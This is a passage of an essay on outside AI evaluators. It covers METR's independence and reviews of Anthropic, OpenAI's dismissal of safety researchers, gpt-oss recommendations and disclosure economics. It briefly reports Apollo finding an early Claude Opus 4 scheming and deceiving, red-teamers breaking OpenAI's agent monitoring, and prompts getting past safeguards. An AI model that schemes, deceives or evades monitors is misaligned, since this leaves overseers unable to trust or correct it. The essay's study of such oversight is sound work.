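Labenz lost his place among GPT-4's testers in late 2022, shortly after he took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board. He had told OpenAI's staff that the next generation of models might be too dangerous to release without advances in safety. When they would not discuss their plans, he felt a duty to tell someone more senior. He asked a few friends in AI safety research, who suggested the board.

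According to Labenz, the board member he spoke to had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Labenz had also consulted another tester, who told OpenAI about their conversation. OpenAI staff then removed Labenz from the group of testers on a video call for talking to outsiders. When the board member looked into it, the staff told her that he could not be trusted. She thanked him for his feedback, said she had heard he was guilty of indiscretions, and told him she would deal with it internally.

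Labenz is the only source for OpenAI's side of these events. The company may have had a fair complaint, because he had discussed an unreleased product with friends who had no role at OpenAI, and many companies would remove a tester for that. Talking to a board member is different, because her job is to oversee the company. Labenz spoke to his friends and the board member within a short time, so the sequence of events does not show which conversation led OpenAI to remove him.

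His removal did little damage to the finding, because he had already tested the model for two months and reported what he found. What the staff reportedly said about him could have done much more damage, because the board member was deciding whether to take his warning seriously and got her assessment of him from the people he had criticised. She could have checked part of the warning herself by asking for access and trying a few harmful requests. In his tests, even a version that OpenAI expected to refuse unsafe requests did not refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

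Labenz considered going to a major newspaper or a member of Congress but decided to wait. A few weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model than the one he had tested and much better safeguards, and he gave the company the benefit of the doubt. 80,000 Hours, which later interviewed him on its podcast, dates his first public account to 22 November 2023. By then he thought OpenAI had earned a lot of his trust, although one of his original prompts for writing fraudulent emails had kept working on GPT-4 until the latest version. He is a more reliable witness than a bitter former tester would be, but the worry about his relationship with OpenAI that had helped to keep him quiet may also have influenced his praise.

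The evaluator Transluce can now take a dispute over redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This committee appears more active than the board member Labenz described. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and had met no resistance. But Not For Private Gain notes that the committee consists only of part-time board members, and found no public evidence that it has its own staff for this work. If the committee has to ask OpenAI's managers whether an evaluator's complaint is justified, it will have the same problem as the board member in 2022.

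### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of its own safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Their case matters to outside evaluators because part of the dispute concerns how one of them communicated with METR.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the departures on 1 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement to the newspaper, which said the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" and had mishandled the information "outside established company procedures". The Journal reported that they had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not say what the information was or who had received it.

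The researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

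OpenAI rejected this on 9 October, saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the company cites its rules on information, while the employees say that contact with outside groups was part of their role.

Both accounts could be largely true. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still tell it something the company's rules forbid, and a manager annoyed by an employee's candour can find a rule the employee broke. It would help to know what OpenAI's written procedures said about contact with METR, and whether colleagues who shared similar material kept their jobs. OpenAI could let someone independent check both without publishing the sensitive information. Until then, outsiders have no good basis for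 choosing between the accounts.

OpenAI kept working with METR after METR's August report on the break-in. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In November OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI was not punishing METR for the August report.

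The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about their dismissal had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. This would also hurt evaluators, because much of what they learn comes from talking to staff. An employee who doesn't know which answers could get them fired will probably say little, and the evaluator won't know what they left out.

Whatever protection whistleblower law offers, a company can easily reduce this fear by writing down what employees may tell an evaluator and giving both sides a copy before the work begins. Such a document would also have helped OpenAI in October, because the company could have pointed to the limit it said the researchers had exceeded.

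### Can METR check Anthropic?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading AI companies give embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. A few days later, Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, is too small, and can stay only as long as Anthropic allows it.

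METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, because they treat close personal relationships with a client as a conflict of interest.

Funding also links METR to Anthropic. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI nonprofits, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR split off. METR also received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the donors expected the money to reach METR, but concedes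 that this is impossible to prove.

METR's finances weaken this part of the argument. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The RAND money, if it is included, makes up about a seventh of that. Other donors may have ties to Anthropic as well, so the total doesn't prove independence, but METR could probably survive the loss of any one grant of that size.

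Gyges also objects that METR accepts free tokens (the units in which companies sell use of their models) that may be worth millions of dollars. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used Anthropic's tokens mostly for data analysis in the November assessment. With $71 million, METR could buy tokens for that purpose if Anthropic stopped giving them away, but it could not buy access to Anthropic's unreleased models or internal records at any price. Anthropic says that an evaluator should not depend financially or operationally on the company it evaluates, and METR is closer to financial independence than to operational independence.

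Gyges is right that METR cannot watch everything Anthropic does. METR tells the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The six employees METR placed at Anthropic in October are about a sixth of its staff. The November assessment took about six months of one person's work and answered one question about the speed of research. But a small team can still be useful if it chooses what to inspect and the company can't predict the choice, as with a tax authority that audits only a fraction of returns.

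The critique appeared before METR's most critical reports on Anthropic, so it could be tested against what METR published over the next two months. People who mainly wanted to please their friends would hardly have published the October review of Anthropic's evidence on misalignment, or the November review in which METR questioned whether the July models were still below the early warning threshold. But in both reviews METR accepted that the overall risk was low.

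After METR's critical review in May, Anthropic let METR assess two new Claude models in September and move into the company's offices in October. A company bent on retaliation would have refused both. But Anthropic was free to refuse, which is the core of Gyges's third argument. METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them, whereas a bank cannot expel its regulator.

Anthropic would find it harder to expel METR outright now that METR's presence is public knowledge. But it could reduce access more quietly by answering questions slowly or scheduling fewer interviews. METR could guard against this by regularly publishing its requests and Anthropic's answers, much as Transluce plans to do for its work at OpenAI.

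METR can check Anthropic in the sense of finding a weak argument and telling the public, which it has done several times, but it can't make the company stop. METR has been open about this limit. It said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. That statement concerned its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, so it does not address Amodei's later comparison with bank supervisors, and Gyges has a point that METR should have rejected the comparison. But Gyges also calls the comparison a malicious lie meant to sabotage regulation, and gives no direct evidence of such a motive.

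Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would be useful even to people who reject the rest of the essay, because they would know whether the people who assess Anthropic have close friends there or only share a building with its staff.

### An experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

Economists have tested whether pollution auditors write harsher reports when they don't depend on the company they audit, but nobody has run such an experiment on AI evaluators. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must submit a yearly audit. The factories chose and paid their own auditors.

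The system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

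The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions during the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system changed four things:

| Change | What it did to the auditor's incentives | Nearest equivalent in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random | A plant could not shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one | None in the agreements documented here; companies choose their evaluators |
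| A central fund paid a flat fee of about $900 | Pay no longer came from the plant | METR takes no fee, but companies still control its access |
| Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced | A false reading might come to light | Evaluators can retest a released model, but not an internal one |
| In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700 | Accuracy paid better than leniency | None in the agreements documented here |

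To measure how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of its plants. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, while the colleges found that 59% did. For 73% of plants, the auditors reported readings just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied with the standard.

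The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of the plants in it just under the limit for soot and dust, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare how the same firm behaved at different plants. These firms reported higher pollution at plants that had neither chosen nor paid them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

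The plants also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those plants and was willing to use them. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants at least once.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

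The finding that carries over best to AI is that the same people report differently when their incentives change, so the integrity of an evaluator's staff does not fully answer worries about dependence. The finding also complicates Gyges's argument. If incentives matter this much, an evaluator with friends at the company but guaranteed access might be tougher than a stranger who hopes to be invited back. This is only a guess, because the experiment did not test friendship.

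The size of the effect carries over much less well. Many auditors in Gujarat sold reports for less than the audit work cost. METR spends months on investigations, publishes its methods and has disclosed its own omissions. Nothing in its record resembles the invented readings in Gujarat, so changing its incentives would remove less misconduct.

AI evaluations are also harder to check. A college could measure the same chimney ten days after an audit, but no instrument measures whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra points out that companies cannot tell with confidence whether a model has merely learned to do well on alignment tests. A second team could repeat some parts of an assessment, such as measuring how often an attack gets past a safeguard, but it could not check in the same way whether the overall risk was "low".

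Random assignment would also be difficult. The Gujarat researchers had 42 audit firms in the first year, all with the same certificate. Very few organisations can assess an advanced AI model from inside the company that makes it, and each has its own speciality. An AI company would also want to screen anyone given access to its confidential information. A workable version might let the company reject an evaluator on security grounds but not choose the replacement.

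Copying only the central fund would probably achieve little, though it is tempting because donors or governments could set one up without the companies' consent. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes supported one another, and that repeat checks give only weak incentives if clients can still choose their auditors, since those known for leniency would keep getting work. METR already takes no fees from the companies, yet in May 2026 it still held back to protect its relationships with them. For a fund to work, the companies would also have to promise to admit whichever qualified evaluator someone else picked.

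## How developers answer critical findings that are published

An evaluator may resist this pressure and publish a critical finding, but the company still decides what to do about it. The publication terms described above protect the evaluator's text but don't require the company to reply.

### Five kinds of answer

Suppose an evaluator reports that a company's monitoring system missed six of ten staged attacks, after the company had told customers that the system was reliable. The company can answer in five ways:

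- It can change a decision, for example by keeping its newest model away from sensitive work until the monitor improves.
- It can revise the document and withdraw the word "reliable", while leaving the monitor as it is.
- It can accept some of the evaluator's recommendations and give reasons for declining the others.
- It can dispute the finding, for example by arguing that the attacks were unrealistic.
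- It can say nothing.

Changing a decision usually does the most for safety, but outsiders can rarely tell whether the criticism caused the change, because companies delay and alter products for many reasons. A revised document is much easier to check, since anyone can compare the two versions, but revising one is also the easiest way for a company to look responsive. Disputing a finding can be the right answer if the evaluator is wrong, and it helps readers when the company gives evidence that others can examine. Silence is the hardest answer to interpret, because the company may be working on a repair, think the criticism is mistaken, or hope that people forget it.

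A published finding that gets no answer may change very little. Customers can switch products and regulators can ask questions, but both need to know whether the fault still exists, and after a few weeks often only the company knows. Findings also go out of date quickly as new models appear. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's section on automated research covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic already had. If a company doesn't explain how it will avoid repeating a fault, the evaluator may have to find it again in the next model's report.

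### What changed after METR's May 2026 review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low". The worry is that AI could speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power between nations, or that an AI with dangerous goals of its own could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of the company's entry-level researchers. It treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, so it concluded that the risk was very low for research in general.

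Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

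Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

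METR objected to the way Anthropic had counted that person. It sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. The original assessed the risk report as it stood. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, assumed Anthropic would make two corrections.

| METR's criticism | Severity | Updated review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Removed |
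| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when it described the improvements in the survey question | Minor | Removed |
| The most sceptical answer covered every probability below 50% | Significant | Kept |
| Employees are probably poor judges of AI's effect on their own work | Significant | Kept |
| Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would become automated before other dangerous research | Significant | Kept |
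| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant | Kept |
| Anthropic questioned only the employees whose answers implied a higher risk | Minor | Kept |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged reassuring answers | Minor | Kept |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Kept |

Anthropic could fix the first two problems by editing a few words. Fixing most of the other seven required a better survey or a better argument, and METR judged in both versions that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

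Correcting the count would not have been enough, because the answer options were also flawed. Suppose all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. All of them would have chosen the most sceptical answer, and Anthropic could have truthfully reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. But a 40% chance would be alarming, and far from the "very low" risk that the survey was supposed to support.

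Anthropic also made a stronger claim in its opening summary than in the section METR reviewed. In the summary, it called Opus 4.6 "far from being able to fully automate" the activities needed for research. In the section, it claimed only that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point. A survey that can't distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance can't show that a model is far from full automation. METR did not list the difference between the two claims among its criticisms, so neither of the two expected corrections would have removed it.

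METR did not accuse Anthropic of manipulating the survey. It had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on the five employees, although it saw only summaries of the conversations with them. Anthropic had also privately given METR other evidence that pointed towards a lower risk, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. So Anthropic's published argument was weaker than the one it could have made.

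METR accepted the low rating because of evidence from outside the risk report, including its own tests. Opus 4.6 had also been in public use for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a risky field of research. This agreement made it easier for Anthropic to leave the argument unchanged, because the rating had turned out to be right. But the argument's weaknesses would matter more for the next model, which would at first have no record of public use. METR wrote that without the outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information and, if Anthropic couldn't supply it, called some of the problems "critical".

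The updated review also doesn't prove that Anthropic made the two corrections. METR said it expected the public version to change along those lines, and promised a further review if Anthropic made changes that materially affected METR's opinions. That promise doesn't clearly cover a correction that Anthropic never makes. METR had better evidence in its earlier review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, because Anthropic sent it a revised document on 3 March, about three weeks after the first version. In both cases METR recommended reading the review of the original. This is good advice, because in the updated May review METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, and someone who read only that review would not guess that there had been a significant one.

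Anthropic may have taken some of the larger criticisms into account later. METR had recommended that Anthropic report measures that give earlier warning of faster progress, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency. In its August risk report, Anthropic discussed leading indicators of acceleration, but it was already monitoring the pace of improvement in February, so it might have included them without METR's advice.

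### Seventeen recommendations on an open model

OpenAI gave a more detailed answer to the outsiders who reviewed its harmful-use experiments for gpt-oss, its downloadable model. METR, one of those reviewers, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI published the model on 5 August 2025, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists what the company adopted and why it declined the rest.

METR (2025) published its own account on 23 October and counted the results as follows:

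| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to bring out the model's dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, so by its own count it declined eight. METR's table shows nine that OpenAI did not fully implement. The difference may come from a recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. METR had marked six of the 17 as highly urgent and judged that OpenAI had implemented five of those.

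OpenAI declined most of the additional tests, although it had asked only for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. Lack of time may still have been the reason, since there might have been time for any one of the tests but not for all of them. OpenAI also excluded some questions from the start, so METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea, or what a group with more resources than the attackers OpenAI had in mind might do with it.

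The recommendations that OpenAI adopted improved its tests by reducing both overestimates and underestimates of what models could do. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so the result on this test could affect whether OpenAI placed a model in its High category for biological risk. OpenAI lowered inflated scores by correcting an earlier version of the test and running all the models again. It also trained the model on laboratory procedures into which o3 had deliberately inserted errors. This gave the model a fairer chance to show what it could do after harmful training.

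METR was fairly generous in counting which of its recommendations OpenAI had implemented. For example, it had asked for graphs showing how performance on the biology and cyber tests rises when a model gets more computing power to answer. OpenAI published such graphs for one test, and METR counted the recommendation as implemented.

OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for the High category. It first replied that it uses "a holistic process" that includes test results, possible threats and available safeguards. METR raised the matter again after seeing OpenAI's published paper on the experiments. OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them.

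The two replies are compatible, because a company can fix thresholds in advance and treat them as one part of a broader judgement. But neither reply lets an outsider check the result. o3 would have counted as High if the rule required a model to beat the experts on three of the four biology tests, but not if it required all four, and only OpenAI knows which rule it used. Publishing the thresholds carries some risk, since a developer could tune a model to land just below them. OpenAI could reduce that risk by showing the thresholds to an outside reviewer before testing begins, which METR suggested as a compromise.

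METR also had to remove a comparison between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, which showed how the company had responded to this same recommendation. OpenAI asked for the removal because it treats unpublished drafts as confidential. METR said its conclusions did not change, but readers lost a way to see what OpenAI had altered after the criticism.

Even so, the arrangement had a big advantage over the May review of Anthropic. METR didn't publish its account until eleven weeks after the release, but it gave its advice while OpenAI could still change the experiments, and OpenAI ran new ones in response. This timing mattered especially for a downloadable model, because a company can't take back copies that people have already made.

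### Apollo's advice against releasing Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the model schemed and deceived so often that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version. Anthropic released the finished model on 22 May and disclosed the advice the same day in its *System Card* (2025), which also contained the company's first detailed assessment of a model's alignment.

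Anthropic deserves credit for this disclosure. The public would probably not have learned of the advice otherwise, and the company would have avoided predictably bad headlines by publishing nothing about its tests. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently faced criticism because their safety documents were late or missing.

It is less clear whether Apollo's advice changed Anthropic's decision. Anthropic did not release the version Apollo tested, so in a literal sense it followed the advice. But developers normally keep training a model after an early test, and Anthropic might have released the same final version if Apollo had found nothing. To show that the advice made a difference, Anthropic would have to identify something it did as a result, such as an extra round of training or a later launch date.

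Anthropic accepted Apollo's results but disputed what they meant. It attributed them largely to the early version being too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, a fault Anthropic had not yet fixed when Apollo ran its tests. The explanation is reasonable. If a model schemes mainly because somebody has told it to pursue a goal by any means, then training it to resist such instructions should also reduce the scheming. But the model might also have had a more general tendency to deceive, which that training would not remove.

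Apollo could have tested this explanation by running the same scenarios on the finished model, but Anthropic did not bring it back to do so before the launch. Readers therefore had only Anthropic's own assessment of the fix. They were later in a similar position with GPT-5.5, when the UK institute could not check OpenAI's final safeguards. Another round of testing by Apollo would have taken some time, but Apollo had advised against deployment after the first round, which is an unusually strong reason for a second.

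Anthropic released Opus 4 with a stricter level of protection, called ASL-3, as a precaution. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes ASL-3 as a set of measures against help with chemical and biological weapons and against theft of the model. These measures may well have been worthwhile, but they address what people might do with Opus 4, while Apollo was worried about what the model might do by itself.

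### The threshold statement of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating how much AI research had accelerated. On 10 November Anthropic changed its position, telling investors that it had met its threshold for such acceleration.

The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous abilities. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" AI doubling the pace of progress.

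A doubling counts only if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it, since a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying more computing power. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. The policy distinguishes the pace of progress from researchers' productivity, so staff who work twice as fast don't necessarily double the pace.

Anthropic's position changed in several steps:

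| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | In its first filing for a sale of shares, Anthropic warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR calculates a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures and considers it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July |
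| 9 November | Anthropic says that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic says that it has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models |

Anthropic had already written on 2 November, three days before METR published its criticism, that it might soon meet the threshold. The last few dates therefore don't establish that the criticism forced Anthropic to change its position.

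The earlier filing doesn't rule out METR's influence either. METR finished its investigation on 29 October and Anthropic read the text before publication, so Anthropic may have known METR's opinion when it wrote the 2 November filing. The two organisations had also examined much of the same internal data, so they could have reached similar conclusions independently.

Anthropic had a separate reason to be careful about its wording. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, is part of an offer of 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a document. Lawyers who would accept "not yet by a factor of 2" in a voluntary safety report might insist on a franker warning in a prospectus. Dated internal records of the decision would help to distinguish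 between these explanations, but Anthropic has not published any.

Anthropic's statement also didn't concede METR's point. METR had criticised a description of models that existed in July, and even METR was not sure that those models had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. Anthropic's determination of 10 November rests on models it expects to build. It is possible to believe that the company had not met the threshold in July, that Mythos 5.2 did not meet it in November, and that the research as a whole was still heading for a doubling.

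A good argument for deciding based on expectations is that benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waits for them will always act late. Anthropic had admitted on 2 November that it once missed an acceleration this way, so critics could fairly have said it had learned nothing if it had waited for proof again.

But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. The August estimate gave readers a number to dispute, and METR could check it against Anthropic's own figures. In November Anthropic gave readers only its conclusion. Zinner points out that the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Anthropic had also stopped METR from describing some of the evidence, including its forecasts for future models.

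When Anthropic made the statement, it said it was "evaluating the implications", so the practical consequences were still uncertain. Under its policy, Anthropic plans at this stage to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people and models. It also plans more ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. Its established bug-bounty programmes pay outsiders to find ways around its safeguards, and it wants its own staff and tools to become better at this than all the participants combined.

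These plans are specific enough for future evaluators to check. METR could ask, for example, how much of the critical work Anthropic now records and whether anyone can switch the recording off. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Meeting the threshold therefore commits the company to less than its policy recommends for the industry.

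Anthropic also did little to draw attention to the change. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was still the August risk report. Someone who followed only its safety pages would have found the August estimate and no sign that the company's position had changed. The new filing also dropped an earlier statement that none of Anthropic's current models exceeded the threshold. Anthropic may have been saving a fuller explanation for the further reports on acceleration it had promised.

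## Committing in advance to publish

In most of the cases so far, the company chose how to treat a report after reading the findings, so outsiders can suspect that the findings influenced its choice even when it behaved well. A company can avoid this suspicion with a **pre-commitment to publish**, which is a binding promise, made before anyone knows the results, to publish the findings whatever they are.

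It is hard to say when a company has broken a general promise of transparency. For example, Anthropic says it is establishing a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, "with clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". Almost any publication would keep that promise unless the company also publishes the criteria, which would let outsiders point to a finding that met them but never appeared.

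A right to publish is also weaker than a commitment to publish. An evaluator with full control over its text may still publish nothing, perhaps to stay on good terms with the company, without either side breaking the agreement. A pre-commitment therefore has to bind the evaluator as well. When Jurkovic and colleagues published their review under Anthropic's veto, they wrote that they expected different terms for future work, which was a sensible forecast but did not commit anyone to those terms.

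### What makes the promise binding

A promise to publish needs at least five terms:

- The evaluator has a signed right to publish. A friendly manager's assurance may not outlast the manager.
- The agreement sets a deadline. Without one, a company can keep asking for corrections and truthfully say that the work continues.
- The agreement lists narrow grounds for redaction and lets the evaluator say whether the cuts affected its conclusions. METR had this second right in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, as part of its own published approach to transparency.
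- Payment does not depend on the result, and the evaluator has no other financial stake in it. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess, since a shareholder can lose money by publishing bad news.
- If the work stops early, the evaluator tells the public who ended it and why. Otherwise the company could escape the other four terms by ending the assessment a week before the draft is due.

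An evaluator that finds something unexpected may need more time than the deadline allows to investigate it thoroughly. For such cases, the agreement can require a short public statement, on the due date, of what the evaluator has finished, what remains, and which side asked for the extension.

Only the company and the evaluator can normally enforce a contract between them, so a commitment to publish will go unenforced if both would rather keep the report private. They can reduce this risk by publishing the terms when the work begins, so that readers can at least see when a report is overdue. They could also give a third party, such as a charity that funds the work, its own right to demand the report.

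### When silence works

Economists have studied when a company gains by hiding what it knows. In their basic model, each report has a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most favourable to the company, and every score is equally likely. The company can publish the report or hide it, but cannot change it. If readers see no report, they guess that its score is the average for companies that stay silent. Each company wants readers to think as well of it as possible.

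If readers know that a report exists, hiding it fails. Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, 1981) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981) explained why. If companies hide every score below 0.5, readers guess 0.25, the average hidden score, so a company with a score of 0.4 does better by publishing. Once companies above 0.25 publish, the guess falls to 0.125, and a company with a score of 0.2 does better by publishing too. This continues until only the worst possible score stays hidden.

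Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considered the case where readers don't know whether a company has anything to disclose. A silent company may then be hiding a bad report or have no report. Here p is the probability that a report exists, and t is the score below which companies hide their reports.

Silence can come about in two ways. With probability 1 − p there is no report, and readers' best guess is the overall average, ½. With probability p × t there is a report with a score below t, and the average of those scores is t/2. Readers who see nothing therefore guess

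[(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t].

A company whose score is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and hiding, so this guess has to equal t. Multiplying out gives

p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0,

and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Probability that a report exists | Companies hide scores below | Chance that a silent company is hiding a report |
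|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

If readers think there is a 50% chance that a company has a report, companies can safely hide about two reports in five, because most silent companies have no report and readers can't easily tell which ones do. Even when readers are 90% sure that a report exists, companies still hide almost a quarter of them. Companies publish every report only when readers are certain that one exists.

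### What a register of commissions would change

A public register would show readers which reports exist. The commissioner and evaluator would file each entry before testing began, giving their names, the question and the due date.

A register has a large effect in the model. Suppose companies commission reports on 50 of 100 new AI systems, and readers know only that, on average, half of systems have a report. The companies then hide about 21 of the 50 reports. If a register shows readers which 50 systems have a report, the companies can't successfully hide any of them.

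Persuading companies to commission more reports without keeping a register does much less. If they commissioned 90, they would hide about 22. The hidden share would fall from 41% to 24%, but the number hidden would hardly change because there would be more reports overall.

A register also helps companies that never commissioned a report. Without a register, readers can't distinguish them from companies that are hiding a report, so they give every silent company a score of 0.41. A register lets readers see that these companies have no report and score them at the overall average of 0.5, which is 0.09 higher.

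Register entries would not have to reveal unreleased products, which developers could object to, because readers in the model need to know only that a report exists. For example, an entry could say that a named company has commissioned one outside assessment, due in March, and leave out the AI model's name until its release. If the company cancels the product, the entry would stay in the register with a note that the work ended. The register would also prevent companies from withdrawing silently, as METR allowed in its Frontier Risk Report, because their names would already be public.

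Evaluators' own websites are a poor substitute for an advance commitment to publish. METR keeps a public list of updates, but it adds its reviews only when they are published, so readers can't use the list to learn of a review that was never published. The list up to 5 November 2026 also leaves out something METR did publish, its August report on the Hugging Face break-in.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

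The weakest assumption is that readers notice silence and draw the right conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in laboratory experiments (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). One player knew a number and could reveal or hide it, and the other had to guess it. Players who hid the number usually had a low one, but the guessers did not lower their guesses enough. Players therefore earned more by hiding the number than the theory predicts, although everyone knew that it existed.

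Extending the model gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose a register tells readers that a report exists, but half of them ignore its absence and keep guessing 0.5. A company that cares about the average guess will then hide every score below one third. It could hide about as many bad reports if there were no register and attentive readers were 75% sure that a report existed. This is the best argument for having a commitment as well as a register, because a commitment removes the option of staying silent instead of relying on readers to punish silence.

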